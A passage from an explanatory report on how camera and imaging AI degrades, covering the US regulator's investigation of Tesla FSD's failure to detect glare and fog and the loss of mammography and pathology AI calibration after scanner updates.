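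Experiments with real water are more realistic than simulations. Das and colleagues describe a setup by Porav and colleagues that records the same scene through two lenses side by side, one with water dripping on it and one clean. *SoilingNet* argues that slow dripping doesn't reproduce rain hitting a lens hard. According to the summary in *Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks*, Pao and colleagues (2024) used a wind tunnel to imitate rain on a moving car and found that water-repellent lenses generally gave better results than lenses on which water spreads. For mud, a carmaker could mount two identical cameras side by side, soil one and drive. The difference between their detections would measure the loss directly, including any effects that simulations leave out.

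## Tesla's camera-only driving system and the US investigation

Tests with artificial mud measure how much accuracy a model loses, but they don't show whether a car on the road detects the loss or warns its driver in time. An unfinished US investigation into Tesla concerns both questions.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras and learned components. Despite its name, it is a driver assistance system, which Tesla now sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The driver has to watch the road throughout and take over when necessary. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, is examining crashes that happened in sun glare, fog and airborne dust while FSD was on. Fog and dust change the scene, and glare arises partly in the glass and the lens, but all three can make the camera image too poor to rely on,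 as mud on the lens can. The suspected defect is in Tesla's degradation detection system, the software for recognising when this has happened.

### From the removal of radar to the first fatal crash

Tesla's cars used radar as well as cameras until mid-2021, when the company began switching to cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the paper that closed the first stage of the investigation, dates the degradation detection system to this change. Tesla sent the system to new and existing cars as a software update. Another update disabled the radar in older cars that still had one, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Without radar, a car has no second sensor to detect what is ahead when glare obscures the camera image, so the driver is the only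 backup and needs to know when to step in.

On 28 November 2023, a car running FSD killed a pedestrian. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a report on the consumer site CarComplaints, identifies the car as a 2021 Model Y. An NHTSA rule, the Standing General Order, requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla reported this crash on 27 June 2024, 212 days after it happened, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. NHTSA gives both dates and mentions updates that Tesla made in response to known crashes, but it doesn't state outright that this crash prompted this update.

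On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. Four crashes prompted it: the fatal one and three involving Model 3 cars, one of which allegedly injured someone. *NHTSA Investigates Tesla Crashes in Low Visibility Conditions* (Hope, 2024) quotes the agency's questions, including whether FSD could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately, and whether similar crashes had occurred.

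On 18 March 2026 the agency closed that evaluation and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the new stage, lists nine crashes and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The new estimate also includes the 2025 and 2026 model years, so the increase of about 800,000 vehicles doesn't mean that a fault has spread.

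NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which opened the case, described the suspected fault as a failure of the system's controls to react appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026, the suspected fault was that the degradation detection system failed to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Under this later definition, a car that can't see through fog is not defective if it detects the fog and warns the driver in good time.

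### What the investigators say failed

The investigators write that in the crashes they reviewed, the system either did not detect common road conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies then revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. In these, FSD also missed the degradation or warned too late for the driver to react, and in every one it had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The finding about a vehicle ahead can't apply to the fatal crash, in which the car hit a pedestrian, although press summaries sometimes extend it to all the crashes.

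The car could lose the vehicle ahead and miss the glare at the same moment because both functions depend on the same cameras. An object detector's output doesn't show what it missed, so the degradation detector has to recognise the problem from the image itself. If the glare looks unlike its training examples, the degradation detector fails along with the object detector, which engineers call a common-cause failure. NHTSA has not published an analysis of this kind for the nine crashes, so this is only a plausible explanation.

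NHTSA lists one death and one injury across nine crashes. Just Auto reports one fatal crash and two injury crashes, probably because NHTSA's table lists two "injury incidents" but only one injured person, and seems to count the fatal crash as one of those incidents. NHTSA learned of two of the crashes directly from Tesla, and of the other seven from the media or reports under the Standing General Order.

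Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give a failure rate, which would require knowing how many miles FSD drove in glare, fog and dust, and how often its warnings came in time. An investigation that starts from crashes will rarely find drivers who got a timely warning and drove on. The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying FSD crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

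### An update that may have affected three crashes

Tesla examined the nine crashes itself and concluded that the updated degradation detection may have affected three of them if it had been installed. That statement is too vague to support Jalopnik's description of it as a failing grade. "Affected" could mean that the driver would have braked in time, or only that the alert would have appeared a second earlier, so the update might have prevented all three crashes or none. For the other six, NHTSA doesn't say whether Tesla found that the update would have made no difference or lacked the data to tell. The update therefore can't be treated as a demonstrated remedy for all nine. When NHTSA upgraded the case, nearly 21 months after work on the update began, the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

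In an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla claimed a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. The name suggests that the network works with raw sensor readings instead of a processed image. This could help because a camera's processor compresses the sensor's wide range of readings into a narrower one, which can turn a bright patch of sky and the pale lorry in front of it into the same white. A network with access to the raw readings might still find the lorry. But raw readings would not help where the sensor itself had reached its maximum, or where light scattered by fog, dust or dirty glass had made the contrast too faint to distinguish from noise. NHTSA has asked Tesla how far the technique reduces or eliminates such conditions, which cars can use it and which have it switched on.

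### What a regulator asks of a degradation detector

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, many with long lists of sub-questions. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) is the most detailed public account of what a regulator wants to know about such a detector. The requests are not findings, since an agency can ask about a weakness that turns out not to exist.

The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle cannot clear, such as particles in the air or a light source that prevents it from classifying what is ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness can fall outside the definition because wipers and headlights deal with them. A crash counts if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before impact, so it still counts if the system switched itself off at the last moment.

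NHTSA wants the delay between a hazard to the camera and a warning to the driver broken down into steps:

| Interval | What a long delay would point to |
|---|---|
| From the obscured view to its recognition | A slow or insensitive detector |
| From recognition to the decision to stay on or disengage | Hesitation in the logic that acts on the detector |
| From detection to the alert | A delay in telling the driver |
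| From the alert to disengagement | Here a long interval helps, since the driver has more time to take over |

An invented example gives an idea of the time available. A car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, when low sun blinds its camera. A stationary vehicle is 240 metres ahead, which leaves eight seconds. Suppose the driver relies on the alert, needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The distance needed to stop is

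30 × 1.5 + 30² / (2 × 7) ≈ 45 + 64 = 109 metres

The alert therefore has to come within the first 131 metres, or about 4.4 seconds. If the detector takes four seconds to recognise the glare and the car takes another second to show the alert, 90 metres remain and the car hits the vehicle at about 59 km/h. A warning "immediately before" the crash, as in the cases NHTSA describes, would be useless at this speed.

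The agency also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. These distances limit how fast the car can safely drive. With the same reaction time and braking, a car that can detect a stationary vehicle only 60 metres ahead in fog has to slow to about 73 km/h to stop in time. The agency also asks Tesla to identify any conditions that the system can't recognise, but Tesla can do this only for conditions it has tested or encountered in a crash.

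For two generations of the detector, named "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", the agency wants four counts: true positives (TP, an impaired view that the detector recognised), false negatives (FN, an impaired view it missed), false positives (FP, a false alarm) and true negatives (TN, a clear view it left alone). Two rates follow from them:

missed alarms = FN / (TP + FN)

false alarms = FP / (FP + TN)

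Overall accuracy can make a detector look excellent even when it misses many impaired views. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 recordings, 200 have an impaired view. A detector that recognises 120 of those 200 and raises 98 false alarms is right 98.2% of the time and has a false alarm rate of only 1%, but it misses 40% of the impaired views.

NHTSA asks for the threshold behind these counts, and when and why any changes to it were made. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust are in the training, validation and test data, and requests ten randomly chosen examples of each condition that triggers the detector. Hand-picked examples could make the categories look cleaner than they are.

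NHTSA has asked Tesla for a list of all changes since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false braking, including their effect on the rate of missed detections. A car that brakes for glare or a patch of mist when the road is clear annoys its driver and can surprise the one behind. Tesla could have retrained the detector with better examples, which might reduce both kinds of error. It could also have raised the detection threshold, which would prevent some false braking but cause the system to miss more hazards. NHTSA has not said that Tesla did this, but counts of both errors before and after each change would show whether it had traded one for the other.

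In the letter, the agency also asks how Tesla defines "regressions", which its internal documents often use to measure performance, and whether that definition has changed over the years. Without this information, nobody outside the company can tell whether a drop in regressions reflects a better detector or a narrower definition.

### A quieter warning

In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla made these changes and whether it tested how they affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to step in.

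A quieter alert is a reasonable choice because people learn to ignore a chime that sounds at every patch of mist. But drivers will notice a silent alert only if they look at the display, and a driver dazzled by the sun has good reason to keep looking at the road. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us*, a Romanian report on the case, makes much the same point about the trade-off. Reaction times from drivers who saw each version would be the best evidence, and NHTSA has asked for any such studies. It has also asked for the colour, size, loudness and duration of every alert, whether the driver can dismiss it, and the confidence threshold that triggers it.

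For each crash, the agency asks Tesla to count separately the visibility alerts the driver could see, those the driver could both see and hear, and those never presented to the driver. Investigators could use the last group to tell whether the car failed to detect the problem or failed to warn the driver. If the log shows that the car registered a degraded view ten seconds before impact but the driver saw no alert, the warning failed. If the log has no such entry, the car failed to detect the problem, and better colours and sounds would not have helped.

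Drivers' beliefs about the system also affect how they respond. NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive Elon Musk and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In another, Tesla claimed that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions. A driver who has read such claims has less reason to take a yellow message seriously. In an email attached to an earlier information request, the agency had already asked Tesla to "revisit its communications" because they conflicted with the company's own manuals, according to EnergyCapital HTX's *US safety agency pressures Texas-based Tesla over full self-driving claims, crash concerns*.

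### The film inside the windscreen

A greasy film on the inside of the windscreen can also make glare worse, whatever the weather. Plastics, glues and foams in a car's interior give off vapours, especially when the car stands in the sun. Some of the vapour condenses on the glass, including in the small enclosed space in front of the forward-facing cameras. In November 2025, Tesla cars began displaying a message about this film.

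The wipers can't remove the film because it is on the inside of the glass. A driver may not notice it, since the camera housing hides that part of the windscreen from inside the car. The film is easiest to see from outside, with a torch held at an angle to the glass. Comparing pictures taken with the sun ahead and the sun behind also helps, because the film degrades the picture most when light falls on it directly. To clean the glass, someone has to open the housing, wipe the inner surface without leaving streaks or touching the lenses, and close the housing without shifting the cameras.

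There is no evidence that the film caused any of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not mention it in its July letter. The closest question was about a December 2024 software update whose release notes mentioned improved camera cleaning and handling of occlusions. The film still matters for interpreting crashes in glare because, like sunlit dirt on a lens, it can wash out the picture at sunset. The recording would then show glare, even if the vehicle ahead might have been visible through a clean windscreen. Investigators would need to know the state of the glass on the day of the crash, which is hard to establish once someone has repaired or cleaned the car.

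### Cameras alone or cameras with radar

In a post that Jalopnik quotes, Musk said Tesla dropped radar because vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier. He also argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be enough.

The argument about noise has substance, because radar can mistake a reflection from a metal sign or a bridge for an obstacle. If the camera shows a clear road, the software has to choose between the two sensors, and if it wrongly chooses the radar, the car brakes unnecessarily. Playtech, which is sympathetic to radar, concedes that it produces false reflections and that combining it with cameras takes care. But the argument depends on the camera usually being right when the two disagree. That assumption is weakest in glare or fog, the conditions NHTSA is investigating.

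Human drivers show that driving by sight is possible, but not that a particular set of cameras and networks matches human sight in difficult light. People also usually know when they are dazzled, and they squint, lower the sun visor or slow down. NHTSA is concerned that Tesla's system lacks an adequate equivalent.

Tesla's main evidence is its accident statistics. Teslarati, an outlet for Tesla enthusiasts, gives the company's North American figures in *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026). Cars with FSD on travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between crashes that set off an airbag, compared with Tesla's estimate of 699,000 miles for the average US car. Teslas driven manually with their active safety features on are a fairer comparison because the cars are similar, and they travelled about 2.1 million miles between such crashes. Compared with those cars, FSD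 had 2.4 to 2.7 times fewer serious crashes per mile, not the roughly seven times fewer that Tesla often cites. Tesla also reports that cars using FSD had 4.1 times fewer collisions than manually driven Teslas over more than 100 million kilometres in five European countries.

These large differences count in favour of FSD as a whole, but they are little evidence about the effect of radar. Drivers decide when to turn FSD on, and the miles they leave to it may be easier than the ones they drive themselves. Supervising drivers may also have prevented crashes that the software would have caused. Most importantly, an average over all weather can look excellent even if the system is dangerous in the small share of miles with glare or dense fog. Settling the question would require comparing the same cars with and without radar in the same poor visibility, and Tesla's published figures don't include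 that comparison.

The case for radar rests mainly on physics. Radio waves pass through fog and dust with little loss, and sunlight doesn't dazzle radar, so it can measure the distance and relative speed of a vehicle that the camera can't see. Jalopnik is too generous in crediting lidar with the same abilities, because lidar uses light and loses range in dense fog. BEVFusion, which supplements its cameras with lidar, gives some experimental support for using a second kind of sensor.

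A radar could also help detect a degraded camera, the task that NHTSA says went wrong. If the radar picks up a solid echo 80 metres ahead and the camera shows an empty road, the disagreement is a reason to suspect the camera. A detector that uses only camera images has no such outside check. But radar would not necessarily have prevented the nine crashes, because simple automotive radars often ignore stationary objects to avoid braking for signs and bridges, and a pedestrian returns a much weaker echo than a car.

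Tesla's engineers may have considered the limits of relying on cameras alone. In reply to NHTSA's first information request, the company provided a document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency now wants all the messages, tests and technical reports connected with it, because it appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of those limits. Electrek (2026), an electric-vehicle news site, presents this as focusing the investigation on the decision to remove radar. Playtech is more careful, noting that the document isn't public and that its title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical scenario.

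Other reports make stronger claims on weaker evidence. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's article, engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and Musk overruled them. He reportedly also wrote privately that high-resolution radar combined with vision would be better than vision alone, but that no satisfactory radar existed at the time. If so, he objected to the radar then available, and better radar would weaken that objection.

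The investigation may end without settling any of this. The alleged defect is a failure to detect a degraded view and warn the driver. Tesla could in principle correct it with cameras alone, by recognising glare sooner and slowing down or returning control to the driver earlier. A car with radar could still have the defect if it detected the problem but didn't warn the driver.

### The state of the investigation

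Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. Failure to respond fully can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. On 5 August the company asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the 24 requests. NHTSA agreed the next day and moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). They include the requests about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, the individual crashes, the driver alerts and the changes to reduce false braking. The August deadline still applied to the requests about the delays between obscured view and alert, the detector's counts and thresholds, and the change from red to yellow.

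By early December 2026, no reply from Tesla, recall or decision to close the case had become public. Tesla may still have replied on time, because its earlier answers were partly or wholly confidential. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked the agency to keep marked parts of the company's first answers secret. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later reply was entirely confidential, so no public version exists. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. The public may therefore never see the most useful figures, such as the share of impaired views that the detector misses, even if the agency receives them.

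NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall, but the analysis can also end with the agency closing the case. In the July letter, the agency already asks Tesla whether it intends to file a recall for every relevant change to the system and, if not, on what technical or legal grounds.

Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD, the system under investigation, in November 2026. It claims that the new visual encoder, the part that turns pictures into features, improved the rate of safety-critical interventions by a factor of 25. Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, a Turkish newspaper report, points out that Tesla hasn't disclosed how it calculated this. Tesla also promises better adaptation to bad weather and has added a quiet mode with fewer visual and audible notices. If that mode also applies to the degradation alert, it would continue the change that NHTSA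 is asking about.

New crashes will need to be interpreted as carefully as the nine earlier ones. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that investigators had not confirmed whether FSD was active at impact or whether poor visibility played any part.

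## Medical AI after a scanner is updated or replaced

A mammography unit, the X-ray machine for breast screening, processes every exposure before a radiologist sees it. Its software reduces noise, sharpens edges and adjusts contrast to suit the human eye. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI companies mostly work with these processed images because hospitals rarely keep the raw ones. So when the manufacturer updates the processing, it also changes the input to any AI that reads the images.

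### A software update in Aberdeen

The clearest field record of this comes from breast screening at NHS Grampian, the public health service around Aberdeen in Scotland. Women aged about 50 to 70 have four X-ray images taken every three years. Two people read the images, and a third settles disagreements. The service invites women with suspicious images back for more tests, which is called a recall and is not the same as an object detector's recall score.

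Researchers ran Mia, a commercial AI from the London company Kheiron, on stored images from 55,916 screenings between April 2016 and March 2019. Mia gives each woman a score from 0 to 1 and recommends recalling her if the score reaches the operating threshold. Its output had no effect on the women's care, so all its recalls are hypothetical.

With Kheiron's preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% recalled by human readers. Mia had trained on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, but nobody had evaluated it on the Hologic model used in Aberdeen, the Selenia Dimensions. It still ranked the women well, with an AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer scores higher than one without) of 0.95. Kheiron therefore used local images to set a new threshold of 0.2938.

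Using that threshold revealed a second problem. Mia's monthly recall rate jumped on four of the five X-ray units, on a different date for each, even though Mia itself had not changed. The technical data stored with the images showed that the jumps coincided with an update of the units' software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

| | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Women Mia would have recalled, monthly range | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
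| Women the first human reader recalled, monthly range | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| Cancers the first reader caught | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| Women without cancer the first reader did not recall | 95.1% | 95.6% |

Different women were examined before and after the update, so this is not a paired experiment. But a change in the population could explain the difference only if it had occurred at each unit on the date of that unit's update, which is very unlikely.

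It is less clear what in the images caused the jump. The researchers mention several enhancements in the update that may have affected the images. Mackenzie and colleagues describe a change in sharpness that was hardly visible to the eye. They also give a different version number and report a fourfold rise rather than a threefold one, so their explanation needs some caution.

A different AI, Google's, also recalled a higher proportion of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions (10.9%) than on an older Hologic model (6.3%). Kelly, Wilson and colleagues tested it on images of 115,973 women from five English screening services (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026).

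Changes like the Aberdeen update can affect human readers too, although the readers there coped well. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined seven properties of the X-ray exposure and equipment, including the machine version. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*, such properties affected both the radiologists and the AI models.

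### How a small shift doubles the recalls

An invented example shows why a fixed threshold is so sensitive to shifts in scores. An AI scores 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer. The healthy women's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, while the scores of the women with cancer have a mean of 60 and the same standard deviation. The threshold is 46, which is 1.6 standard deviations above the healthy mean, so 5.5% of the healthy women score above it.

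An update then adds 4 points to every score. The threshold is now 1.2 standard deviations above the healthy mean, and 11.5% of the healthy women exceed it.

| | Healthy women recalled | Cancers caught, of 80 | Share of all women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update, threshold 46 | 544 | 74 | 6.2% |
| Scores 4 points higher, threshold 46 | 1,142 | 77 | 12.2% |
| Scores 4 points higher, threshold 50 | 544 | 74 | 6.2% |
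| Scores 4 points lower, threshold 46 | 226 | 67 | 2.9% |

The AUC is 0.98 in all four rows because every woman's score moved by the same amount, which left their order unchanged. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would miss the change. Raising the threshold by 4 points restores the old results exactly.

The last row is the more dangerous case because fewer recalls look like an improvement, and the seven additional missed cancers may not come to light for years. Staff will notice an upward shift because it brings many healthy women back to the clinic.

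A change of equipment can alter the share of cancers an AI catches, even when its AUC stays almost the same. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* compared images from two manufacturers at the same threshold. The AI caught 90.1% of the cancers on one manufacturer's images and 81.8% on the other's, with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.92.

A new threshold works this well only if the update preserves the order of the scores. If sharper edges raise the scores of women with harmless calcium deposits but not those of women with tumours, some healthy women will move above women with tumours, and changing the threshold can't correct the order. Mia's AUC of 0.95 covers images from both software versions combined, so it doesn't measure how well Mia ranked women after the update.

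### Choosing a new threshold

Recalibration changes the threshold at which the AI flags an image and leaves the model itself unchanged. The hospital runs the AI on recent images from its own machines and compares the results with the women's later diagnoses. It then chooses the threshold that gives the balance it wants between missed cancers and unnecessary recalls, and checks that threshold on images and diagnoses from other women.

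For Aberdeen, Kheiron received 16,204 screenings. They came from 200 women with confirmed cancer, 4,000 whose next screening three years later was also clear, and 8,000 who had no cancer on record but no later clear screening to confirm this. After the researchers discovered the effect of the update, Kheiron set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. Few of the cancers were from after the update, so Kheiron received 35 more from one of the updated units to make the second threshold less dependent on chance.

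The researchers then tested both thresholds on 45,444 screenings that had played no part in setting them:

| | Recalled | Screen-detected cancers caught, of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 13.0% | 277 |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 |

The new thresholds avoided 16,033 recalls but missed 21 cancers that the old one would have caught, about one for every 760 recalls avoided. Someone with medical responsibility has to choose the target, because statistics can't determine whether that trade-off is acceptable. Even the recalibrated Mia recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader, and Kheiron recommends using it alongside human readers.

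The number of cases needed depends on what the hospital wants to know. For a share p measured on n cases, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

A recall rate of 10% measured on 1,000 women has a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points, so a few weeks of screening can reveal a jump like the one in Aberdeen. The share of cancers caught is much harder to measure because only women with cancer count towards the sample. If the AI catches 87% of cancers, measuring that share to within 5 percentage points takes about 175 cancers. Kelly and colleagues estimate that checking each group of women takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, which they equate with 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. That number of examinations looks too low, because readers in their study found about eight cancers per 1,000 women, and at that rate it would take roughly 19,000 to 25,000.

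Images from healthy women are plentiful, so a hospital doesn't need to process all of them. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, used a Swedish collection with 867 cancer examinations and about 40,000 healthy ones from a single year. They kept all the cancer examinations but only five healthy ones for each, then gave the healthy ones more weight to restore the true proportions. The resulting 5,201 examinations produced nearly the same accuracy figures as the full set. This saves computing and storage, but the hospital still has to wait just as long to collect enough cancer cases.

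### Cancers that surface late

Aberdeen's five units together found 450 cancers in three years, or 12.5 a month. At that rate, it would take 12 to 16 months after an update of all five to collect the 150 to 200 cancers that Kelly and colleagues recommend, and the sample would include only cancers that the human readers had found.

Comparing an AI with human readers too soon after screening favours the readers. If the AI flags a woman whose tumour neither reader can see, the flag first counts as a false alarm, but it proves correct if she is diagnosed two years later, between screenings. Schurz and colleagues found that radiologists had caught 93% of the cancers diagnosed within 12 months of the examination, but only 73% of those diagnosed within 24 months and 54% of those diagnosed within 36. The three AIs in the study matched the radiologists only with the 36-month follow-up, which the researchers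 consider the shortest fair period.

Because follow-up takes so long, the images are old by the time their outcomes are known, which is why Schurz and colleagues had to leave out their images from 2019 to 2022. The software may also have changed by then. Mackenzie and colleagues traced the software of 26 Hologic units over 14 years and found between two and six versions in use at once. One version lasted ten years, but others lasted only one or two. A hospital that waits three years for complete outcomes may therefore set a threshold for software it no longer uses.

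Kelly and colleagues tried a quicker method when they ran Google's AI in the background at two London screening services, starting in late 2023. They had set its thresholds with historical data, mostly from 2016. Outcomes were not yet available after about two weeks, so they compared the AI's recall rate with the first human reader's. The AI's rate was supposed to stay within two percentage points of the reader's.

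| | AI, initial threshold | First reader | AI, new threshold | First reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The new threshold met the target at the first service but clearly missed it at the second. The AUC, measured per breast, was 0.98 in the old and new data, so the system seems to have ranked breasts as well as before. Kelly and colleagues attribute the higher recall rates to several changes since 2016, including newer X-ray units, stricter human readers and a different mix of patients. The effects of these changes can't be separated using recall rates. The rates also varied considerably from week to week. Factories and hospitals use control charts to tell a lasting change from this kind of ordinary variation.

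If an update makes the AI worse at ranking scans by suspicion, a hospital can still match the usual recall rate by raising the threshold, but the AI will miss more cancers. The recall rate is therefore useful as an early warning and for setting a provisional threshold, but the hospital still has to check the AI's results against cancers as they become known.

Aberdeen later avoided some of the problem by postponing all hardware and software changes to its X-ray units during a 2023 study. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, in which a newer version of Mia ran during normal screening. Kheiron had recommended recalibrating first, but time and approval procedures didn't allow it, so the study used thresholds based on the older images. Mia flagged 14.6% of the women, compared with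 13.0% in the earlier work. The researchers suggest that chance or an intervening update of the X-ray software may explain the increase.

The service used Mia in a way that limited the harm from a badly set threshold. Both human readers gave their opinions before anyone saw Mia's. Senior readers then reviewed the 1,345 women whom only Mia had flagged for recall and invited 55 back, of whom 11 had cancer. A threshold that was too low would have given the senior readers more cases to review, while women would still have had the normal double reading if it was too high. This protection is weaker if an AI replaces one of the readers.

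### Where a new threshold was not enough

A breast-screening programme in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen used X-ray units from three manufacturers. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI, ProFound AI, on 22,673 of the programme's examinations. These included 130 cancers, 15 of which were found within a year after screening had missed them. The AI's scores run from 0 to 100.

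To choose thresholds, the researchers maximised the Youden index:

J = share of cancers flagged + share of healthy women not flagged − 1

They did this once for all units together, which gave a threshold of 23, and then separately for each manufacturer.

| Unit | Median score | Flagged at 23 | Cancers flagged at 23 | Own threshold | Flagged | Cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 23.5% | 67 of 74 | 37 | 12.9% | 65 of 74 |
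| GE | 8 | 22.7% | 19 of 21 | 30 | 17.2% | 19 of 21 |
| Philips | 3 | 5.0% | 23 of 35 | 16 | 8.4% | 27 of 35 |

The downward shift occurred at the Philips unit, where the AI, using the shared threshold, flagged few women and missed a third of the cancers. Each unit examined different women, but Philips images still scored lower after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density, family history and earlier surgery.

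Separate thresholds reduced the total number of flagged women by almost a third without lowering the number of cancers caught. But on the Philips unit, the AI still missed 8 of 35 cancers, while the radiologists had missed 2. Blum and colleagues suspect that the AI was trained on too few Philips images, and they conclude that a programme may have to stop using an AI on a particular device.

The exact thresholds deserve less trust than the general pattern. There were too few cancers to hold some back for testing, so the researchers chose and judged the thresholds on the same examinations, which tends to make the results look better than they are. Using the Youden index also implies a medical judgement about how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer. On the Philips unit, with 35 cancers and 5,729 other examinations, that number is 164, and it comes only from the ratio of the two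 groups in the data.

Philips images don't produce low scores with every AI. Schurz and colleagues set thresholds for three other AIs on images from one manufacturer and applied them to images from another. Thresholds from Philips images were too high for GE images, the reverse of what St. Gallen's results would suggest, and the AIs detected 13% to 33% fewer cancers. Thresholds from GE images were too low for Philips images, and false alarms rose by 63% with one AI and more than fivefold with the other two. The shift depends on the AI as well as the brand of machine, so a hospital can't look up a correction by brand alone.

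Even machines of the same brand and model can differ in their software and settings. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 British mammography systems in 2023 and early 2024. Each of the seven models had between two and seven software versions. Some Siemens units used 80% of the standard X-ray dose and others 150%, which changes the noise in the image, and one screening centre used its own processing settings. The audit didn't run any AI on the images, so it didn't measure how much this variation reduces accuracy.

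### One slide on several scanners

Mammography studies have to compare different women, since nobody can justify giving a woman a second dose of X-rays just to test an update. In pathology, the same glass slide can go through any number of scanners. The slide holds a thin, stained slice of tissue for a pathologist to examine, and the scanner turns it into a very large digital image for the AI.

Earlier tests compared hospitals instead. Camelyon17-WILDS, a benchmark from 2021, contains image patches of lymph nodes from five Dutch hospitals. Developers train a model on patches from three hospitals to recognise tumour tissue, tune it on the fourth and test it on the fifth. Standard networks lost much of their accuracy at the fifth hospital. But hospitals differ in patients, staining and scanners, so the benchmark can't show how much of the loss comes from the scanner.

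Scanning one slide twice removes the other causes. If s_A and s_B are the AI's scores for the same slide on scanners A and B, then

d = s_B − s_A

contains no difference in patient, tissue or stain. The average of d over many slides is the shift that a new threshold could correct. Its spread shows how much the scanners disagree about individual slides, which a threshold can't correct. Two scans on the same machine also differ slightly, for example in focus, so a careful test repeats scans on A to find out how much of the spread is ordinary noise.

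Researchers now apply such tests to pathology foundation models, which are large networks that learn general features of tissue from huge collections of slides. A smaller model then uses these features for a specific diagnosis. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) tested several foundation models on slides from multiple scanners and found that their output depended on the scanner, although developers had hoped that the broad training would prevent this.

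*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which the same slides were scanned on different scanners. The AUC stayed largely stable, but calibration, or how well the stated probabilities match real frequencies, shifted with the scanner. The same pattern appeared in mammography, but here differences between patients can't explain it. Larger models and models with more training data were not reliably more robust. The paper also cites PathoROB, a benchmark that tested 20 foundation models on data from 34 medical centres and found persistent sensitivity to non-biological differences.

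A model's features can reveal this dependence before any diagnosis goes wrong. The model turns each image patch into a list of numbers, its features, which mark a point in a high-dimensional space. Ideally, tumour patches lie near each other whichever scanner produced them. If a tumour patch from scanner A lies closer to healthy tissue from A than to the same tumour scanned on B, the features are grouping patches by scanner. A diagnostic model built on them can then take the same kind of shortcut as a network that relies on one camera's traces.

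### How far the remedies go

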